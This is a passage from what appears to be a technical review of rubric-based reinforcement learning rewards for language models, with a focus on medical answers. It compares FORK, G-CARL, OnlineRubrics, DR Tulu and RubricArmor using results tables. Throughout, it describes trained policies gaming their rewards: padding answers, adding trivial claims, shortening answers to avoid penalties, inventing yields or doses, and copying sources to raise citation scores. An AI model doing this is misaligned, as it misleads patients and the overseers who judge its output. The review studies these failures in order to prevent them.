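Patients with complicated problems could be badly served. Suppose the pregnant patient asks about eight medicines, the rubric covers only three, and each medicine needs the same number of sentences. An answer that covers all eight has a recall of 1 and a precision of 3/8, so its F-score is 0.55, while an answer that covers only the three in the rubric scores 1.00. FORK therefore deducts 45 points for those five extra paragraphs, compared with about 15 under the length penalty.

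How often this happens depends on how complete the rubrics are. RubricHub's medical rubrics have about 27 criteria, so a sensible sentence will probably match at least one. HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question, so a reward like FORK would count most of a good answer as waste. Ryu and colleagues trained only on model-written rubrics, and nobody has tried the method on short, expert-written ones.

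In another version of the reward, Ryu and colleagues have the grader write criteria against useless content. They warn it that sentences without credit may include "relevant points the rubric did not ask for".

They also tested whether shared credit identifies necessary sentences. They took 40 of the base model's answers, containing 723 sentences, and deleted the sentences the method marked as unnecessary. The rubric score hardly changed until they had removed 40% of all sentences. When they used the direct question to choose which sentences to delete, the score fell gradually from the start. The test shows that the sentences deleted by the method weren't needed to satisfy the rubric, which is how the method defines necessity, but it can't show whether a patient would have wanted them.

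Each criterion distributes one point of credit regardless of its weight, so a sentence that satisfies a minor formatting criterion gets as much protection as one that tells the parent to seek urgent care.

### Judging relevance without the rubric

A source document can replace the rubric when the task is summarization. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write doctors' notes from consultation transcripts. GPT-4o first listed the facts in each transcript. The reward is an F-score that combines recall (the share of those facts that the note contains) and precision (the share of the note's claims that the transcript supports). Because the list of facts comes from the transcript, nobody has to foresee what a good note should include.

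On held-out conversations, precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%, with smaller gains on a separate benchmark, ACI-Bench. It is encouraging that both improved, but the same GPT-4o fact-checking system supplied the training reward and these measurements. When GPT-5 compared notes from the trained and base models, it preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity and rated the two about equal on factual accuracy. The reward also treats all facts alike, so including a patient's remark about parking raises it as much as including a penicillin allergy.

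Most medical questions don't come with a transcript that contains the answer. *G-CARL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, covers an intermediate case, in which a patient uploads a medical report and asks what it means. The method splits each answer into claims and checks whether each is supported and relevant. A claim is supported if it agrees with passages from drug labels, textbooks and clinical guidelines, or with established medical consensus. It is relevant if it concerns the report, answers the patient's question, or gives context that the case requires. A useful but unlisted point can therefore count in the answer's favour, which FORK doesn't allow.

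A claim-based reward also needs a way to keep answers from getting shorter. Xie and colleagues estimate how many valid claims a good answer to each question should contain, and their reward combines precision with progress towards that number. They add a checklist for each case, which a model drafts and clinicians correct. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way raised the share of supported claims from 93.5% to 96.6% and the share of checklist items met from 60.7% to 72.2%. Training without the claim checks still raised the share of supported claims to 95.4%, so on this task a checklist reward didn't make the model less accurate.

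*Baichuan-M3* describes a claim check used alongside a medical rubric in a much larger model. The developers saw that a model could exploit a penalty on the share of false claims by adding true but trivial statements or by saying less. They counter the trivial statements by grouping similar claims and giving more weight to those closest in meaning to the answer's own sentences. To discourage the model from saying less, they apply almost no penalty to an answer that scores below 0.75 on the rubric and the full penalty only above 0.95.

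This reduced the share of claims that a search of medical sources contradicted from 4.68% to 2.45%, while the HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 65.1. However, the sliding penalty can grow faster than the rubric score, so a better rubric score can lower the total reward. For example, if 15% of an answer's claims are false or unconfirmed, raising its rubric score from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers its total reward from about 0.79 to 0.76.

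### How far to trust the sentence checks

Every version of this approach depends on a language model's judgement of individual sentences. The grader that Ryu and colleagues chose, Qwen3.6-35B, had the best average of five candidates, but its direct judgements of necessity had a correlation of only 0.53 with those of the frontier models. When it was asked what credit makes a sentence necessary, as FORK does, the correlation was 0.76. For truth, its correlation was 0.70, and the weakest candidate's was 0.35. These figures come from 40 answers by the base model, and training may produce sentences that are harder to judge. Ryu and colleagues also didn't check how reliable the matching of sentences to criteria is, though FORK's credit depends on it.

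FORK's grader uses its own knowledge to decide whether a sentence is true. Looking claims up appears to help, since removing the medical sources from G-CARL's reward lowered the share of supported claims from 96.6% to 94.3%. But a training run can produce thousands of claims per step, and looking up every one is slow. Baichuan's developers store earlier verdicts and reuse them for claims with similar wording, which removes about 85% of searches. They admit that this can treat two claims with slightly different doses as the same. They rely on grouping similar claims to correct such mistakes, but that grouping seems likely to confuse the same doses. Wrong doses are also among the errors that rubrics are worst at catching.

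Almost all the evidence that these rewards produce better answers also comes from models. For FORK, models wrote the rubrics, graded the training answers, selected the grader and judged the results. The judge is also instructed to penalize the faults that FORK was built to remove, although FORK won under the second prompt too. The two medical experts in the *ConRub-Med* study rated the clinical relevance of the rubrics' criteria but did not rate the model's answers.

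Baidu ran the best test with human experts. Three clinicians compared G-CARL's answers to 250 held-out cases with those of rivals, which were copies of the same model trained either to imitate reference answers or to earn an overall mark from a judge. The clinicians didn't know which model had written each answer, and the majority decided each case. They preferred G-CARL's answer for medical accuracy in 136 cases and a rival's in 85. For how well the answer met the patient's needs, they preferred G-CARL's in 106 cases and a rival's in 64. The remaining cases were ties. Fifty people without medical training also found G-CARL's answers easier to understand. The clinicians judged the complete method, including its clinician-corrected checklists, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of checking each claim.

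## Can criteria be added during training as new failures appear?

Criteria can be added during training, and the resulting policies usually score a few points higher than policies trained on fixed rubrics. But a language model usually writes the new criteria, so they cover only the failures it detects. When Ryu and colleagues tested the best-known method with a judge that counts errors and padding, the trained model lost to its base model about nine times out of ten on medical questions.

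### Comparing two answers to find missing criteria

Rezaei and colleagues call their method OnlineRubrics. It starts from a human-written rubric and repeats these steps each time a prompt comes up in training:

1. The current policy and a control model both answer the prompt. The control is either the base model or the policy as it was one step earlier.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini receives the rubric and one answer from each model. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with positive weights. It does this for eight pairs of answers.
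3. A further request merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The grader scores the policy's answers on the human-written and new criteria together.

Under its instructions, o3-mini must look for answers that exploit loopholes in the rubric, and must base every criterion on something in one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge. In the algorithm as printed, the new criteria last for one step. When the prompt comes up again, o3-mini starts again from the human-written rubric.

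Rezaei and colleagues found that models identify new criteria more easily from two answers than from one. If the base model wrote answer A to the fever question and the policy wrote answer B, o3-mini might notice the unnecessary paragraphs and add the criterion "contains only advice the parent needs". Each valid criterion added lowers the total weight of the missing criteria, which also lowers the limit that Rezaei and colleagues proved on the gap between the true and actual training updates.

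They trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of prompts. The generalist set has 1,500 prompts with about 10 criteria each, and the expert set has 1,864 science and maths prompts with 18 criteria each. In the table, the GPQA-Diamond scores come from training on the expert set and the others from training on the generalist set.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
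|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Marks out of ten, no rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Model-written rubrics | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human-written, plus a fixed general requirement | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
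| OnlineRubrics, compared with base model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The largest gain over human-written rubrics alone is 8.6 points, on AlpacaEval. Correcting for length reduces it to between 2.4 and 3.5 points, so much of it probably came from longer answers. On the corrected score, OnlineRubrics beat the fixed general requirement by only 0.1 to 1.2 points. The gain of up to 1.9 points on GPQA-Diamond is about four of its 198 questions.

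Human-written rubrics probably left the corrected score almost unchanged, at 28.0% compared with 28.2% for the base model. The paper's text first gives 26.9% for these rubrics, but the results table lists that figure for marks out of ten and gives 28.0% for human-written rubrics. The text also uses 28.0% in a later comparison.

### What the new criteria ask for

Rezaei and colleagues had a model sort the new criteria by theme. The ten most common themes include practicality (8.3%), organization (6.6%), and the handling of uncertainty (5.0%). Only one of the ten (7.7%) is about answers that game the rubric, for example by listing too many things.

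One of the printed examples is a request for an economical way to make 1,1,4,4-tetramethylcyclohexane from glyoxal, with a list of hazards. A human expert wrote 20 criteria, six of them penalties, mostly for specific chemical mistakes. o3-mini added 13. One rewards a concise answer, but five reward further material: monitoring of each reaction, purification, an alternative route, an economic analysis and advice on scaling up. At least four of the 13 overlap with the expert's criteria. The additions carry 43 points, compared with 51 for the expert's positive criteria, so the reward depends almost as much on o3-mini's criteria as on the expert's.

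Another new criterion, worth 4 points, rewards precise details such as yields, temperatures and reaction times. A policy can earn these points by inventing a yield if the grader can't tell it's invented. Similarly, o3-mini might treat answer B's precise dose as an advantage over answer A and write a criterion that rewards it. Rezaei and colleagues made this kind of mistake themselves with the false claim in the limewater example.

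The method produced a criterion requiring the answer to stay in one language, which few chemists would have written in advance. But the researchers had instructed o3-mini to watch for sudden changes of language, so they had probably already noticed this failure. The model then wrote the matching criterion for each prompt.

### Why did OnlineRubrics do worse in a later test?

Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with OnlineRubrics and other methods. They trained the same base model on RubricHub's medical rubrics and used the judge prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues.

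| | Base model | Plain rubric score | OnlineRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted criteria met | 22.6% | 35.7% | 38.7% |
| Sentences both necessary and true | 46.6% | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| Absence-based criteria met | 40.4% | 37.2% | 36.9% |
| Average length (characters) | 2,432 | 9,195 | 8,736 |
| Wins against base model, RubricHub | | 3.1% | 10.6% |
| Wins against base model, HealthBench | | 7.1% | 22.1% |

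OnlineRubrics won three times as often as the plain rubric policy, but the judge still preferred the base model in most comparisons. It also met more of the original criteria than any other method in the study. Yet its answers were only 5% shorter than those of the plain rubric policy, and almost three quarters of their sentences were false or unnecessary. One would expect this if most of the new criteria ask for additions.

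Several differences could explain why the method looked better in the original study:

- **The judge's instructions.** Rezaei and colleagues' judge compared answers on qualities that included depth and level of detail, although its prompt also told it to ignore length. Ryu and colleagues did not run OnlineRubrics under that prompt. Another of their policies, trained with extra criteria written during training, won far more often under it, so the judge's instructions could account for much of the difference.
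- **The amount of training.** Both studies made three passes through their prompts with 16 answers to each, but Ryu and colleagues had 12,519 prompts. Their policy therefore had seven to eight times as much practice at exploiting its reward.
- **The original rubrics.** Eight new criteria make up about 43% of a generalist rubric and 31% of an expert one. RubricHub's medical rubrics have about 27 criteria, which would reduce the share to 23%.

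Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Running OnlineRubrics on human-written rubrics and judging the run with both prompts would take few resources and settle the first point.

Ryu and colleagues also tried adding criteria against useless or false content. Criteria written before training gave a win rate of 32.6% on HealthBench, while new criteria written at every training step gave 14.0%. The difference may be due to what the model writing the criteria was shown, rather than to timing. Before training, it compared a base answer with one from a policy already trained on the plain rubric score, so it had a clear example of the faults that would eventually appear. During training, it saw one current answer and had nothing to compare it with.

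### Which criteria to keep

If new criteria accumulate, rubrics become too long to grade with, and many criteria also stop being useful. *RARE* (2026) tracks how often all eight answers in a group get full credit on a criterion, and reports that this happened with more and more of the initial criteria as training went on. To test whether updating the rubric helps, the researchers copied the model at three points in training and continued training from each with either the old rubric or a revised one. The revised rubric gave better results at all three points under a fixed scoring method.

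In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports using web searches. Before training, a model searches the web for each question and writes initial criteria, which stay in use throughout. During training, GPT-4.1 reads a group of reports along with the material the trained model found, then adds positive criteria that reward strengths or new facts the rubric lacks, and negative criteria that penalize bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to get a high citation score.

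The search results give this method an advantage over OnlineRubrics, because the model that writes the criteria has evidence to check reports against. If a policy's search found the correct dose of a fever medicine, GPT-4.1 could notice that a report gives a different one.

To keep the list short, the researchers delete any added criterion on which every answer gets the same score, then keep those whose scores vary most. The deletion doesn't affect the current update, but the fault may return later, when the criterion is gone. The ranking also disadvantages rare faults. In a group of eight answers, a criterion that four answers fail has a standard deviation of 0.50, and one that a single answer fails has 0.33. A criterion for a common layout flaw would therefore displace one for a rare but dangerous error.

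*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a paper on AI agents that improve the software around them, describes a way to add criteria without forgetting earlier ones. A new criterion starts on probation and becomes active once it proves useful for diagnosis. If the failure disappears, the criterion becomes dormant, but it can be reactivated if the failure returns. The researchers retire only criteria that stay uninformative.

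Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The criteria added during training seem to account for a small part of that gain. In a separate comparison, removing them lowered the average score by up to 2 points, though the gap widened as training continued. All four benchmarks grade reports against rubrics that people wrote or checked, so the scores are weak evidence about faults that rubrics tend to miss. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward during training didn't always mean a higher benchmark score.

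*AMARIS* (2026) adds a memory of diagnoses from earlier in training, which it uses to revise criteria and weights when a failure recurs. On three tests of instruction following, it scored 81.9, 87.0 and 37.2, against 80.4, 83.7 and 35.0 for the best rival listed. A version with a single rubric shared by all prompts scored only 0.4 to 0.8 points below the per-prompt version on six of seven benchmarks, and above it on the seventh. Differences that small are about the size of the reported uncertainty, so the evidence that each prompt needs its own evolving rubric is weak.

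Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang, Guo and colleagues, hides a random part of the rubric at each step. All answers in a group have the same criteria hidden, and at least three criteria always remain. With an 8-billion-parameter model, hiding about half the criteria raised the late-training score given by the stronger judge from 28.2 to 30.1 on HealthBench's hardest questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on ResearchQA. The best score at any point in training hardly changed.

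Their results also raise a doubt about keeping the criteria that vary most. They tried a related method that gives those criteria more weight, and it did worse than plain rubric training. The extra weight probably concentrates training pressure on whatever the policy is currently learning to exploit, whereas dropout spreads it out. However, DR Tulu still gained from its version of keeping the most variable criteria.

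Dropout, which hides criteria at random, works less well when some criteria are duplicates. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria as a block, which improved the score further. OnlineRubrics would need to do the same, since some of the criteria it adds repeat what the expert wrote.

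### Rewording criteria instead of adding them

Fan and Yoon designed MetaRubric to deal with graders that give credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet. After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often, without letting a minor criterion outweigh an essential one. A model also proposes clearer wording. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", so that a general remark about regional differences no longer earns the points. The researchers accept a rewording only if it improves agreement with a panel of stronger models and doesn't change the requirement.

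This last rule keeps the rubric close to what the physicians intended, but it also prevents the method from filling gaps in the rubric. MetaRubric's reward does include overall checks for unsupported claims and padding, which work like catch-all criteria.

The method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over standard GRPO, depending on the base model. These questions have known answers, so the gain doesn't depend on a rubric. The results on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest questions, with Qwen3-4B, are harder to interpret:

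| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.8 |
| GRPO | 10.6 |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm | 13.3 |
| MetaRubric | 13.0 |
| New run on MetaRubric's final rubrics | 9.0 |

A policy trained from the start on the final rubrics gained almost nothing. Those rubrics suited the mistakes of a policy late in training, and Fan and Yoon conclude that the sequence of changes is part of why the method works. So a developer can't just reuse an evolved rubric as a more complete version of the original. MetaRubric also did no better here than a different training algorithm without rubric adaptation. Each result comes from a single run.

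*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found a similar tendency towards sharper wording during training. The share of criteria that only named a topic fell from 20.9% to 9.9%, and the share that stated an expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. The rubrics stayed at about five criteria each. Sharper criteria are harder to satisfy with vague statements, but the sharper wording doesn't make the rubric cover anything new.

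### Searching for failures before training

Other researchers try to provoke failures before they appear in training. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors in the reward matter most among the best answers, because training pushes the policy toward them. The base model rarely writes such answers, so the researchers use answers from stronger models or rewritten answers. A model then compares several strong and varied answers and writes criteria that separate the excellent ones from the great ones.

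In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes an answer that meets every criterion in a rubric but contains a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model repairs the rubric, and the repair counts only if the bad answer then loses points. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric checks that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, and the bad answer does so but places Paris in Asia. The repair adds a check on that fact, but if the check covers only the continent, an answer that puts Paris on the Danube would still get full marks.

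The team tested how often rubrics gave the higher score to the better of two answers. Averaged over nine sets of answer pairs, RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the method of Zhang and colleagues and 70.1% for rubrics from a single request. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects without writing an answer, which supports the idea that failures are easier to find in a real answer than to imagine. In later training runs with three small models, RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that corrected for length or style.

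The average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so most repairs presumably tightened existing criteria. The researchers acknowledge that a mistaken judge can introduce errors into the rubric. The attacking model must also find an exploit before the policy does, and the policy makes hundreds of thousands of attempts during training.

*Rubrics on Trial* shows that adding a criterion can also do harm. The researchers added one plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics and asked models to pick the better version. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash read only the text of HealthBench rubrics, it chose correctly 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. When it compared answers written to satisfy each version, it chose correctly 91% of the time.

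Their method applies this test to every proposed criterion twice. First, a model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it so that it doesn't. Next, it writes the best answer it can *without* meeting the criterion, then edits that one to meet it. The method keeps the criterion only if the version that meets it wins both comparisons. Suppose a proposed criterion requires an answer to a simple multiple-choice question to check the options in two separate steps. Removing the steps from an answer built around them leaves it with no reasoning, so the criterion looks valuable. But a good one-step answer doesn't improve when a second step is added, so the criterion is rejected.

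The resulting rubrics picked the better answer 79.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the method of Zhang and colleagues. Without the second test, the figure was 76.1%. In the chemistry example, this procedure might well have rejected the criterion on scaling up production, which the user never asked about. Several answers must be written and checked for each candidate criterion, so running the procedure at every training step would take a lot of computation.

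### Failures that the comparing model can't detect

All these methods depend on a model recognizing faults, and it may not know enough to notice one like a made-up drug dose. *SERPO* (2026) is an extreme case because frozen copies of the initial model both write the criteria and grade the answers, so faults that the initial model doesn't know enough to recognize go undetected throughout training. Shao and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B, the model they were training, write the criteria and do the grading. After 1,000 steps its average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT models did both jobs and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Most of the measured benefit therefore doesn't need a stronger model, though these rubric-based benchmarks might not register faults that only a stronger model would catch.

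The choice of control also matters, because comparing the current policy with the one from a step earlier can miss a fault that spreads slowly. Suppose that 95% of the current policy's answers invent a dose, compared with 10% of the base model's. If we pair an answer from each, the two will differ on this point in 86% of pairs. If we instead pair the current policy's answers with those of the previous policy, which behaves almost identically, only about 10% of pairs will differ. However, Rezaei and colleagues found that both controls worked about equally well on their benchmarks.

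Changing the rubric also makes rewards incomparable over time. Suppose the fever rubric gains a fifth criterion, "does not invent a medicine dose", worth 5 points. Answer B's score drops from 1.00 to 0.78 although the answer hasn't changed. GRPO can still work because it compares only answers to the same prompt at the same step. But a developer who watches the average reward can't tell whether the policy is getting worse or the rubric stricter. The developer can find out by also scoring a sample of answers on a fixed rubric, and Rezaei and colleagues evaluated their policies that way.

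### Sending failures back to experts

Experts could notice faults that the comparing model misses, and several projects give them part of the job. In *APTER* (2026), experts inspect samples of answers and rubrics, including cases where they disagree with the grader. They decide whether the fault lies in the policy, the grader, the rubric for that prompt, or the general criteria behind all the rubrics, and each diagnosis leads to a different repair. The general criteria stay fixed during a training run, so fixing a newly discovered gap in them affects only the next run.

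*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) requires less work from experts, who only have to comment on documents. One model uses the current rubric to predict those comments, and another revises the rubric where the predictions fail. A concern missing from the rubric shows up as a comment that the first model didn't predict.

For coding agents, *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) describes how two models proposed patterns that separate successful sessions from failed ones. Experts merged, split and reworded the proposals until 24 remained. Some of the patterns concern the user's reaction, such as corrections, frustration or a request to undo the work. These reactions can reveal a failure that no model would have recognized in the agent's output.

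Replacing o3-mini entirely with experts would take far too much time. OnlineRubrics makes about 45,000 comparisons in three passes through the expert prompts, which would take experts more than 3,700 hours at five minutes each. If experts instead read only 50 answers at each of ten points in training and spent ten minutes on each answer, they would need about 83 hours, roughly the time the ClinConsensus physicians needed to write five to ten cases. A sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing a fault that occurs in one answer out of 50.

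The experts would read answers to only a few hundred of the thousands of prompts, so adding a criterion to one prompt would do little. They would have to turn each fault into a rule that applies to many prompts, as Huang and colleagues did with self-praise. But a grader can spot self-praise much more easily than an invented dose.
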